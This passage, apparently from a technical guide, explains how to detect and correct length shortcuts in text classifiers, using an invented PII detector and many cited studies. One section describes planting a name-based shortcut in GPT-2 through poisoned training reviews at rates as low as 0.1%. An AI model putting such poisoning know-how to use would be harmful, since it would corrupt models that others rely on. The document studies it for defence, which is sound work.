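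Verma then removed the subject labels, the name of the news agency (which appears in 99% of the real articles) and duplicate articles, because of which 19% of the test articles were also in the training set. The F1 of a simple word-frequency classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It was still 0.926 after the 1,000 words with the largest weights were deleted. The remaining clues were spread across each publisher's style, such as "said" and weekday names in Reuters articles and "featured image" in the fake ones. Length probably contributed little, because the two classes average 396 and 437 words and Verma scaled the features to remove the effect of length.

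Subject labels predict the answer perfectly in the dataset, but a classifier that receives only the article's text cannot use them. Any text classifier can work out length, though a 90% score from length alone shows only that the shortcut is available.

A length-only baseline that nearly matches the real model doesn't prove that the model relies on length, either. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that estimate the probability that a function in a computer program has a security flaw. Longer functions have flaws more often. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flawed function scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring functions by length alone gave 0.813, and CodeBERT, a language model for program code, reached 0.836. CodeBERT might have learned little besides length, or it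 might have reached a similar score by using the content of the code.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this distinction on sentence pairs in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, usually from the second sentence alone, and edited the context so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the context would keep giving the old label. RoBERTa gave the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, but in only 42% when the second sentence went from possibly true to necessarily true. The title therefore slightly overstates the result.

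In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested models on ten datasets by replacing one part of each input with the corresponding part of another example chosen at random. How much models relied on the unchanged part depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 relied on it more when the prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test improved.

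A detector may rely on length even if a length-only baseline scores no better than chance. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word added to each sentence of a pair. Neither code word identifies the label by itself, but the two together always do. Length and channel could combine in the same way if long emails and short chats usually contain PII, while short emails and long chats usually don't. Over the whole dataset, length alone and channel alone could each score 50%, but a detector that used both would nearly always be right. Running the length-only baseline separately on each channel would reveal this pattern.

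The same example is an exception to a rule in *Bias in the Shadows*, where Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in network traffic by ranking features by how much information each one carries about the label. They argue that any shortcut must carry some, though an informative feature need not be a shortcut. The first claim is true of a feature that a model uses by itself, but not of two features that are informative only in combination.

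### Results by group

Suppose a detector is right on 98% of aligned examples and 40% of conflicting ones. Its accuracy on the original mix is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40%, or 92.2%. Reporting accuracy separately for each of the four groups exposes the problem, provided the test set has enough messages in each group.

A random test set of 1,000 messages would contain only about 50 short ones with PII. If the detector finds 40 of them, its recall is 80%, with a standard error of

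√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or nearly 6 percentage points. The true recall could easily be 70% or 90%. With 400 such messages, the standard error would be 2 points.

To collect 400 short messages that contain PII by random sampling, people would have to label about 8,000 messages. If they labelled only short messages, 10% of which contain PII, they would need about 4,000. If they labelled only the messages that the detector flags, the test set would contain none of its misses and recall would appear to be 100%. Once a test set contains extra messages from the rare groups, its plain average no longer estimates accuracy in use, so the developers have to weight each group's accuracy by the share of messages they expect from that group.

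Small groups also tend to make worst-group accuracy look lower than it is, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If a detector's true accuracy is 90% in all four groups and each has 50 test messages, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 86% on average.

A large gap between groups is a reason to suspect that the detector relies on length, but the gap could have other causes. Short messages may give the detector less context, as with the bare phone numbers that Privacy Filter often missed. Long harmless messages may contain more order numbers and product codes that look like PII.

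You can control for length by comparing only texts of similar length. Bian and colleagues paired flawed functions with sound ones whose lengths differed by no more than about 5%. The AUROC of the length rule fell to 0.502, close to chance, as expected, and CodeBERT's fell from 0.836 to 0.670. CodeBERT can therefore distinguish some flawed functions by their content, but much less well than its overall score suggests.

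They also measured the rank correlation between length and CodeBERT's score among the sound functions only, and it was 0.85. Including the flawed functions would have been misleading, because they tend to be longer and even a perfect model would score them higher. A high correlation among sound functions is stronger evidence that the model relies on length, though a long function also has more code that might resemble a flaw. Ruling out that explanation requires changing the length of a given text.

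### Changing the length of a message

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. It combines simple examples with known answers and two kinds of tests that edit the input. Invariance tests make edits that should not change the output, such as adding remarks about the weather, while directional tests make edits that should change it in a known way. Neither kind of edit needs labelled data, because the tester compares two outputs of the same model. In one invariance test, random web links and user names were added to tweets about airlines. Five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial services, changed their predictions for 7% to 25% of the tweets. The links and names were short and meaningless, so this shows sensitivity to irrelevant text more than to length.

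The other paper, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), proposed that the people who build a dataset also make small edits to its test examples, usually edits that change the correct label. A model passes a contrast set only if it labels every example in the set correctly. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the original tests. For many datasets, making about 1,000 edited examples took roughly a week of one person's time.

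A useful contrast set for a PII detector pairs each message with a copy in which the same number of harmless words replaces the personal data, as in the earlier sensitivity test. A detector that looks only at length would give both messages the same label, so it would be right on half of the messages but would fail every pair. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can reveal a fault but not rule one out. A detector could pass these pairs and still raise its score by a few points for every extra sentence.

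Padding tests check for that effect. Bian and colleagues compared versions of functions from before and after a programmer repaired a flaw. Repairs usually add code, so the repaired version tends to be longer. CodeBERT gave the flawed version the higher score in only 12% of 133 such pairs. They then padded the flawed version with text that does not change what the program does, first to match the repaired version's length and then to exceed it by the original difference. The table shows how often the flawed version then scored higher.

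| Text added to the flawed version | Equal length | Flawed version longer |
|---|---|---|
| Real comments from other functions | 83% | 91% |
| Comments written by a language model | 51% | 71% |
| Declarations of unused variables | 71% | 72% |
| Comments made only of hyphens | 28% | 45% |

As a control, they added the same real comments to both versions, which preserved the difference in length. The flawed version then scored higher in only 20% of pairs, so most of the rise to 91% came from the change in relative length. But CodeBERT does not respond to length alone, because the rows of the table would then be much more alike. With another model, GraphCodeBERT, hyphens made almost no difference. A test with only one kind of filler could therefore greatly overstate or understate the effect of length.

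A PII padding test should use several fillers, preferably sentences from real harmless messages in the same channel. The sentences should contain no names or numbers, and the detector should give each one a low score on its own. Rows of full stops and incomplete messages are less suitable because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model's response to such inputs may only reflect how unfamiliar they are.

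Filler can affect how people read a text even when it doesn't change the logic. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes a test that adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each pair. This can't change the correct label, but human annotators agreed with the original labels only 85% of the time. They might have disagreed with some of those labels without the filler too. It is still sensible to have someone read a sample of the padded messages and confirm that the PII label hasn't changed.

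Padding can also move the PII. If all the filler goes before a phone number, the number ends up late in the message, and the detector may respond to its position instead of the message's length. The tester can put the filler before the PII in half of the messages and after it in the other half, and compare the results. Truncation causes a more obvious error, because a detector that reads only the first 512 tokens will never receive a phone number that follows 600 tokens of filler. Bian and colleagues avoided this problem by using only functions that still fitted within the model's limit after padding.

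The tester should then plot the detector's score against the number of words added, with a separate line for each filler. The score is more informative than the verdict because it can change a lot without crossing the threshold. In the fully trained two-input detector, the log-odds would jump by 4.4 when a message passed 50 words, as length's contribution changed from −2.2 to +2.2.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, moves one cue while leaving the agent's error in place. It measures both the judges' accuracy and how often they follow the cue, because a judge can depend on a cue without following it. For the same reason, a padding test should count how many verdicts change in each direction.

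The reverse test is to trim a long message, removing filler but keeping the PII and words such as "ring me back on". Trimming requires no new text, but someone has to decide which sentences are filler.

These tests can separate a length shortcut from real difficulty with long text, as long as they include messages without PII.

| What the detector does | Padded message with PII | Padded message without PII | Typical errors |
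|---|---|---|---|
| Treats length as a sign of PII | Score rises | Score rises | Misses in short messages, false alarms in long ones |
| Loses track of PII in long text | Score falls | Little change | Misses in long messages |
| Splits the message and keeps the highest score of any part | Little change | Score rises only if some part of the filler scores high by itself | False alarms in long messages |

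A detector may both treat length as a sign of PII and miss PII in long text. These two effects can cancel out and leave a flat line for messages with PII, but the line for harmless messages would still rise.

### Messages from another source

Testing the detector on another source, such as text messages or letters, requires labels but no editing. The developer counts how often the detector gives each verdict. If it gives nearly every message the same verdict, as in Haroon's Urdu test, that is an obvious warning.

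Verma shows that an ordinary held-out test can fail to give that warning. DistilBERT, trained on articles about some of the subjects in ISOT, had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles about those subjects and 0.26 on articles about other subjects. On the other subjects, it found 99.9% of the fake articles, but only 15% of the articles it labelled fake were fake. Verma says the model labelled almost everything fake, although the figures imply that the share was about 80%.

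Some of the drop in F1 came from a change in the mix of real and fake articles, and a similar change probably affected Roblox's test of its detector on essays. Only 12% of the new articles were fake, compared with 46% in the ordinary test. Verma corrected for this by removing real articles at random until the mix was the same. DistilBERT's F1 rose to 0.69, so a large loss remained. A simpler linear classifier's F1, which had dropped from 0.99 to 0.81, recovered to 0.94, so most of its loss came from the mix. A PII team can avoid this problem by comparing recall and the false-alarm rate, neither of which depends directly on how common PII is.

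The source of the new test data also matters. When Verma tested the classifiers on later articles from the same publishers, the classifiers did almost as well as before, because the publishers' styles had not changed. A PII detector that relies on length could similarly pass a test on next month's emails, because length and PII would probably still be linked in the same way. Messages from a channel where that link is different would be a much harder test.

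As with the Urdu articles, a classifier's complete failure on new data does not show that length is the cause. Haroon trained a model to detect irony in tweets and reports that it gave nearly every post from a debate forum the same label. Both classes of tweets averaged about 14 words, so the model could not have learned from them a simple rule that longer texts are ironic. This result is weak evidence, however, because the paper says elsewhere that a technical error prevented the test from being completed. Verma also tried the ISOT classifiers on 1,267 short political claims, where their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57. The claims averaged 18 words and the ISOT articles 415, but judging a single claim is also a different task from judging an article, so length may not explain the low scores.

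### A worked audit

Suppose a team audits the detector from the first example, which scores 95% on the original mix. All numbers below are invented.

The length-only baseline scores 90%, so the detector could have learned length as a shortcut. The team then collects 400 test messages for each group. As before, the detector flags 99% of long messages with PII but only 60% of short ones. Among messages without PII, it flags 30% of long ones and 2% of short ones. The standard errors are at most 2.5 points, so chance cannot explain these gaps.

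Next, the team pads the 800 short messages. It uses three fillers from real messages, puts the filler before the original text in half of the cases, and keeps every message within the detector's limit.

| Words added | Flagged, with PII | Flagged, without PII |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% |
| 20 | 71% | 6% |
| 40 | 84% | 14% |
| 80 | 93% | 24% |

The results differ by at most three points across all three fillers and both positions. As a control, the team replaces some of the original filler with new filler of the same length. The detector then flags 61% and 3%, so the new wording has little effect by itself.

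Both columns rise, as they would if the detector treated length as a sign of PII. Padding accounts for 33 points of the 39-point gap between short and long messages with PII, and for 22 points of the 28-point gap between those without it. The rest may come from differences in content, such as the order numbers in long complaints.

The team also replaces the PII in the long messages with the same number of harmless words. The share of these messages that the detector flags falls from 99% to 35%, so the detector responds to personal data as well as to length.

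Finally, the team tries the detector on a collection of text messages and a collection of letters, each with PII in half of its items. The detector flags 31% of the text messages and 65% of the letters. A team that checked only whether it put nearly every item in a collection into the same class would have missed the problem. On the letters, the detector finds nearly all the PII but sends 30% of the harmless letters to reviewers, which the organisation may be able to accept. It misses 40% of the text messages that contain PII, so the team should not use it on text messages.

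## How are shortcuts found that nobody suspected?

Developers run a padding test only if they already suspect that a detector relies on length. The detector might instead rely on greetings, bullet points or the footer of one office's emails, which developers won't test for if they haven't noticed them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to search for shortcuts without naming them first. Most of these methods have difficulty finding length because it is a property of the whole message, not of any word in it.

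### Rules proposed by a language model

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, starts by showing a language model small batches of training examples with the labels hidden. The model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and the pipeline merges duplicates. On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, this reduced 625 proposals to 172 distinct rules.

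The pipeline then runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests whether the rule is associated with a label, correcting for the large number of tests. A rule must pass on two separate parts of the data. The pipeline ranks the rules that pass by the strength of the association, the share of the label's examples that the rule covers and how often the rule is right, and keeps the top ten.

The next step is the first to use the classifier. It tests whether the classifier chooses the label associated with the rule unusually often on examples where the rule is true but the correct label is different. If so, a language model edits examples to make the rule false while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the rule is now false, and another language model judges whether the correct label is unchanged. The pipeline counts the rule as a shortcut if the edits lower the classifier's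 probability for the associated label by a significant amount that is at least 3 percentage points.

All ten rules passed the first check on both models. The edits confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The largest effect came from removing the pattern in which the two sentences share more than two words, which lowered BERT's probability for "must be true" by 15 points. One confirmed rule is that the label is more often "might be true" when the second sentence is more than one and a half times as long as the first. Removing that length pattern lowered BERT's probability for that label by 11 points, and RoBERTa relied on it too.

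The rule that failed on both models had the highest odds ratio of the ten, at 10. It requires a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this rule is a weak example, because removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing two of the rules that passed on BERT. Only 1% of contradictions fit the pattern, so there may have been too few examples to confirm an effect.

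For sentiment, the rules were lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent". Thirteen of the 20 rules had enough examples to test, and none had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment itself. But an editor who removes "superb" and keeps the review favourable has to praise the film in other words. The test therefore shows that BERT does not depend on those particular words, but it does not measure how much BERT depends on words of praise in general.

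The confirmed rules can also help repair a model, because they divide the training data into groups without hand labelling. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59% to 72% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70%. On HANS, a test of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading, a different training method raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65%, but neither method was best on both tasks.

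A simpler search through single words did less well on CivilComments. Its top ten words were all insults, whereas UNMASK also found mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Even after the same statistical checks, the single-word rules gave a worst-group accuracy of 68%. No list of words can express a rule about length, but UNMASK's language model proposes such rules. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on a benchmark for reward models, length and formatting dominated the results for one of the benchmark's six parts.

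### How "more than 50 words" would fare

Suppose a team runs UNMASK on the invented set of 10,000 messages and on the detector that scores 95%.

| Stage | Expected result for the length rule | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The language model writes a rule that counts words | It proposes no length rule, or one with an unhelpful threshold |
| Statistics | The odds ratio is 81, and the rule covers 90% of messages with PII | An optional filter removes rules that cover nearly all of a class, on the assumption that they define it |
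| Merging | The length rule survives | The pipeline keeps a close relative, such as "more than three sentences", and drops the word count |
| Check on conflicting examples | The detector flags 30% of long messages without PII and 2% of short ones | The detector has memorised its training messages, so the difference disappears |
| Edits | Shortening a message lowers the probability of PII | The edit is too small, or it changes more than the length |

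Editing is the most difficult stage. An editor can cut the desk-lamp complaint from 57 words to 48 by deleting "because I work until seven most evenings this month", which leaves the name and address in place. The fully trained two-input detector has a threshold at exactly 50 words, so this edit would lower its probability of PII by about 8 points, and the pipeline would confirm the rule. But if a detector's score rises gently with each extra word, the same edit might lower it by less than 3 points, and the pipeline would clear the detector even though it also uses length.

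Larger cuts have the opposite problem. To bring a 400-word letter below 50 words, the editor has to rewrite it. Suppose the letter contains a name, an address and a phone number, and the short version keeps only the phone number. The correct label is still PII, so the second language model accepts the edit. The detector may reasonably become less confident because the text contains less personal data, but the pipeline would attribute the change to length. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label, but an edit can keep the label and still remove some of the evidence for it.

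An edit cannot hold everything else fixed. When several rules are true of one example, the pipeline also removes them together by default, so the measured effect is an upper limit on each rule's own effect. A PII team could reduce both problems by requiring the editor to copy exactly all personal data and the words that identify it, and by running the padding test on any length rule.

### Why highlighted words rarely show length

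Feature attribution methods score each word by its importance to a prediction, usually showing the scores as highlights. They are convenient for finding unexpected shortcuts because a developer can read some highlighted messages and look for words that should not matter.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested how well attribution methods find shortcuts by planting some. They added invented tokens to some training texts and let the tokens determine the label. The trained models classified new texts containing these tokens almost perfectly, while models trained without them scored 50%, so a correct attribution method should rank those tokens highest. For BERT, one of the simplest methods, which measures how sensitive the output is to each token, ranked the planted tokens at the top at least 99% of the time on seven of nine datasets. A common variant,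 which multiplies these sensitivities by the input, succeeded only 29% to 59% of the time. On an older type of network, the simple method was right only about half the time on six of the nine datasets.

The study covered only shortcuts made of particular tokens because highlights suit those best. Highlights can miss a shortcut based on length. Suppose a detector adds 2 to its score for a phone number and 0.05 for every word. In a 60-word message, length contributes 3 to the score, more than the phone number does. But deleting any one ordinary word changes the score by only 0.05, so the phone number is highlighted brightly and the other words faintly and evenly, as they would be for a good detector. If the detector instead uses a threshold of 50 words, deleting one word from the message doesn't change length's contribution, so the highlights don't show it at all.

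Several popular methods also hide the effect of length by keeping the number of tokens fixed. Integrated Gradients compares a text with a baseline, typically a blank text of the same length, and divides the difference in output among the tokens. Any effect that length alone has on both outputs cancels out. LIME removes random sets of words and measures how the prediction changes. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME worked better when it replaced words with a placeholder than when it deleted them, but placeholders would be the wrong choice for detecting a length shortcut because they preserve the length.

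In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution methods could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The methods also sometimes pointed to a planted feature in models that did not use it. In a study with 200 participants, the explanations did not help anyone detect a shortcut they had not been told about. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing from a different measure that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Message length resembles the blur more than the tag, so the pessimistic result seems the safer guide here.

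A newer approach scores large parts of the input instead of single words. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that receive an image and a text, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. Planting a line in the text that revealed the answer raised the text's average share from 41% to 73%. By comparing each prediction with a reference set, the method flagged all the image shortcuts and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A PII team could similarly divide each message into personal data and everything else, although it would need to locate the personal data first. A large contribution from "everything else" would be a warning even if nobody had thought of length.

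### How rare can a shortcut be?

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked inside a model to see how it processes a shortcut. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In a few training reviews, they replaced actors' names so that one chosen actor appeared only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones.

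Only 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 reviews were altered, but inserting the "bad" actor into favourable test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor into unfavourable ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% were altered, the model misclassified all reviews with the conflicting actor. The effect was still clear at 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, and some of it remained when the actor matched the label only 80% of the time.

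A PII detector could therefore learn a shortcut from a small set of unusual messages. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 messages are pasted records of more than 2,000 words, and all of them contain PII. Neither a table that divides messages at 50 words nor average accuracy would show this. However, a model may need more examples to learn a shortcut based on length than one based on an actor's name, since a name is a distinctive string that it can easily single out.

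Eshuijs and colleagues traced the shortcut by running the model on a review with the chosen actor's name and again with a neutral name, then copying internal activations from one run to the other. If copying one component's output changes the prediction, that component contributes to the effect. Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads in the last layers, which responded to the name and pushed the prediction towards a label. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed the results on reviews with the original names.

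The researchers then used these heads to build an attribution method, which separated shortcut names from neutral ones more clearly than LIME or Integrated Gradients. They warn that the method may mislead when a model collects information about the whole text in one token, such as a final full stop. BERT appears to store sentence length this way. If a classifier relied on message length, the method might highlight the last full stop of every long message, and a developer who hadn't thought of length could easily dismiss that as noise.

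### Probes and erasure

A probe that reads length accurately from a detector's activations does not show that the detector uses length. Language models represent length before any fine-tuning, so a probe could probably read it from a perfect PII detector too.

For a linear classifier, the difference is easy to state. Let h be the activations for a message, w the classifier's weights and u a direction of length 1 along which long and short messages differ. The classifier's score is w · h, and the part that comes from direction u is

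(w · u)(u · h)

The probe shows that u · h varies with message length. The detector uses that variation only if w · u is not zero. To test this, researchers erase the direction u by replacing h with h − (u · h)u and check whether the verdicts change. If the gap in false alarms between long and short messages shrinks, the detector was using the direction.

Erasing length can also erase information about PII, depending on which data is used to find u. Some erasure methods guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the erased property. In the 10,000 messages, whether a message contains PII predicts whether it is long with 90% accuracy, so a method with this guarantee must also remove most of the information about PII. The detector would then get much worse even if it had never used length. Finding u on a set with equal numbers in all four groups avoids this, because length and PII are unrelated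 there.

This may help explain a result in UNMASK. Ravuru and Srivastava used such a method, LEACE, to erase the directions of the confirmed shortcuts, and BERT lost about 15 points of accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On SNLI, BERT lost 18 points and RoBERTa lost about 2.

Erasing random directions as well is a useful control. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear classifiers on language-model activations to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. Erasing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered the detectors' accuracy on unseen datasets by an average of 1.75 points, while erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference. But accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, so the erased directions evidently contained useful information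 along with the shortcut.

Unchanged performance after erasure isn't conclusive either. When Fomin removed 14 internal features that looked like shortcuts, overall performance changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place. A detector that lost its direction for word count could likewise estimate length from sentence count.

### Finding faults in the data with sparse autoencoders

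Rakuten's probes used the features of a sparse autoencoder to detect PII. Comparing how often each feature is active in two classes can also reveal differences that nobody was looking for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made this comparison while building a detector for harmful requests. One of the features that best separated the classes responded to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers corrected this difference and several others in formatting before training their final detectors.

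They doubt they would have noticed the question marks with ordinary probes alone, but add that simpler methods have found similar faults, for example reading the texts to which a probe responds most strongly. The autoencoder can come from a different model than the one the developer plans to train, because the fault is in the data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a search of this kind through a language model's training data. The search found that maths questions in a special format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers.

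If the messages with PII are longer, hundreds of unrelated features will seem to indicate PII in such a comparison. For example, a feature that is active on 1% of tokens, whatever the subject, appears at least once in 18% of 20-token messages and in 55% of 80-token messages. A developer who looks only at the top of the list might blame commas or the past tense. Dividing each count by the number of tokens would make most of these differences disappear, which would suggest that length caused them.

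The way a tool displays examples can also affect whether people find a shortcut. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, rank features by how often a classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Their tool shows a few tokens around the place where the feature activates. In a pilot with five doctoral students, the students often asked to see the whole text, partly because they could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong. Short extracts would also hide the length of a message.

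Fomin adds a test that needs only a record of where each example came from. He retrains the classifier with one dataset left out at a time and looks for features whose weight drops sharply. Of one model's 50 highest-weighted features, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign. In the earlier example of emails and chats, length and PII were unrelated within each channel, so a detector trained only on emails would give length almost no weight, and the test would flag it. If annotators had skipped awkward messages in both channels, length would keep its weight and the test would miss it.

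### Learning from the detector's errors

A detector's mistakes can also reveal a shortcut. With the accuracies given earlier, the 95% detector makes 485 errors on the 10,000 messages. It misses 245 messages with PII, and 200 of those are short, although short messages make up only 10% of the PII class. Sorting the misses by word count would make the pattern obvious.

A developer who has no particular shortcut in mind can use an algorithm to cluster the errors by their activations, then read each cluster. The clusters may form around topics such as deliveries, refunds and appointments instead of message length, with short messages spread across all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that clusters are labelled only with numbers, so a person still has to work out what their members have in common. A cluster may also reflect a real difficulty, such as phone numbers in an unfamiliar format,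 rather than a shortcut.

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use an image classifier's errors to find shortcuts. Their method needs the correct class labels but no labels for the suspected bias. It splits the classifier's activations into about ten concepts. For each misclassified image, it nudges the activations in the direction that would correct the answer and records which concepts appear or disappear. They reason that a misclassified waterbird already has a bird's features, so a concept that the correction adds, such as a water background, is probably a shortcut. Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on pictures of birds and 10.4 on pictures of faces, without retraining.

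In a PII detector, the same correction might add "long message" to short messages that contain PII and remove it from long messages that do not. That would work only if length were one of the extracted concepts, but the method finds its concepts in small patches of images, and a small extract of a message does not show how long the whole message is. The reasoning could also fail where a detector misses a phone number because it does not recognise the format, since the correction would then add a legitimate concept.

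Another method, Spare, clusters examples early in training, according to Wang and colleagues. This works well for a shortcut that the model learns first, as the two-input detector learns length. Early in training, the detector's outputs form two tight clusters, one of long messages and one of short. In each cluster, the examples with the less common label are the ones that conflict with the shortcut.

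All of these methods depend on examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. When RoBERTa was trained on Amazon reviews whose length perfectly predicted their sentiment, it made no errors on reviews with the same pattern, which left none to cluster. Early clusters would have matched the labels. No statistic can separate length from sentiment in such a dataset, so a developer has to edit some texts or collect new ones.

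## How does balancing the data by length help?

If the training data contains some conflicting messages, developers can make them count for more. The length rule scores 90% on the 10,000 invented messages, but it would score 50% if all four groups counted equally in training, so learning it would not help the detector. Developers can equalise the groups by discarding messages from the large ones or by giving more weight to messages from the small ones.

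### Balancing the ten thousand messages

Subsampling keeps every message in the smallest groups and a random selection from the others. Here it keeps 500 messages from each group, so the detector trains on 2,000 messages and never sees the other 8,000. Reweighting keeps all the messages and multiplies the loss on each one by

weight = P(length) × P(label) / P(length, label)

The numerator is the share of messages that would be in the group if length and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that is actually in it. The weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45, or about 0.56, for aligned messages and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05, or 5, for conflicting ones.

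| Group | Messages | Kept by subsampling | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with PII | 4,500 | 500 | 0.56 | 2,500 |
| Short, with PII | 500 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Long, without PII | 500 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Short, without PII | 4,500 | 500 | 0.56 | 2,500 |

Uneven weights make any average less precise, because it depends heavily on a few messages. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which comes to 3,600 here. Reweighting therefore gives the team roughly the precision of 3,600 equally weighted messages, compared with 2,000 from subsampling. A third option, upsampling, shows the detector each conflicting message nine times as often as an aligned one. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) that upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average.

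Balancing reduces the two-input detector's starting gradient for length from 0.4 to ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, while the gradient for content is still 0.049. The length weight stays at zero throughout training, and the detector learns the content from the first step.

Balancing can lower accuracy on the original mix of messages. Suppose the content cue is right only 80% of the time. The detector trained on the original data follows length whenever length and content disagree, so it scores 90% overall but 0% on messages whose length suggests the wrong label. The balanced detector scores 80% in every group. A team that compared average accuracy on a random test set would wrongly choose the detector that relies on length.

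Equal groups also mean that half of the training messages contain PII. If the share is 5% in actual use, the detector's probabilities will be too high, and the team will have to adjust its threshold. Stratifying by length requires only that the share be the same in every length band, so the team could instead weight the messages to make it 5% in each.

### What balancing can miss

A single cut at 50 words still leaves differences in length between PII and harmless messages on each side of the cut. Suppose 80% of the long messages with PII have more than 150 words, but only 20% of the long harmless ones do. On the balanced data, a rule that flags everything over 150 words is right for 80% of long messages and 50% of short ones, or 65% overall. Narrower bands reduce this problem, but some will contain very few messages with one of the labels. In a band with 300 PII messages and 3 harmless ones,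 the weight for each harmless message is about 50, and the detector may learn whatever those three have in common. If the bands are narrow enough, a length-only baseline trained on the exact lengths of the balanced messages should do no better than guessing.

If a band contains only one label, no weight can balance it, because the formula divides by zero. This happens with the 30 pasted records of more than 2,000 words in the earlier example, which all contain PII. The team can either add records of similar length without PII or drop the 30 records, which leaves no very long messages in the detector's training data.

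The unit of length matters too, because tokenizers usually split phone numbers, email addresses and unusual surnames into several tokens. If a team balances messages by word count, those with PII will probably still have more tokens. It is safer to count tokens with the detector's own tokenizer, after any truncation, and then check words and characters as well. Even an exact match on tokens has a side effect in very short messages. A 12-token message with an 8-token address has only 4 tokens of other text, while one without PII has 12, so having more of this other text becomes a weak sign that a message is harmless.

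Balancing length can also leave another shortcut in place. In the earlier mix of emails and chats, the channel caused the link between length and PII, and length was unrelated to PII within each channel. After the team balances the four groups, a rule that flags every email and no chats still scores 75%, down from 95%. Balancing also creates a new link between length and PII within each channel. Among emails, about 99% of the short ones now contain PII, by weight, compared with 67% of the long ones. A detector that recognises emails by their greetings could learn to be more likely to flag the short ones.

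In this case the team should balance the labels within each channel. That removes the link between channel and PII, and also the link between length and PII, because the channel was its only cause. If the team doesn't know the cause, it can balance channel and length together, but this creates eight groups, and the smallest, short emails without PII, has only about 12 messages. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) criticizes group-based methods in general on the grounds that each additional spurious correlation shrinks the groups, and a handful of examples represents its group poorly however much weight it gets.

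Reweighting can even strengthen a shortcut. Suppose 400 of the 500 long harmless messages are newsletters with the word "unsubscribe" at the bottom, and no other messages contain it. Before reweighting, the word appears in 8% of harmless messages. When each newsletter has a weight of 5, it appears in 40% of them by weight, so the detector is more likely to treat the word as a sign that a message is harmless. It might then miss a customer's name and address in a newsletter.

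Annotation errors cause a similar problem. If annotators mislabel 1% of messages at random, 45 of the 4,500 long messages with PII will be labelled harmless. They make up about 8% of the small group of long messages with that label, and each gets the group's high weight. Some newer methods address spurious correlations and label errors together. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes one, KNN-RAD, that first corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, then retrains the classifier's last layer.

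### Dropping or rewriting reviews

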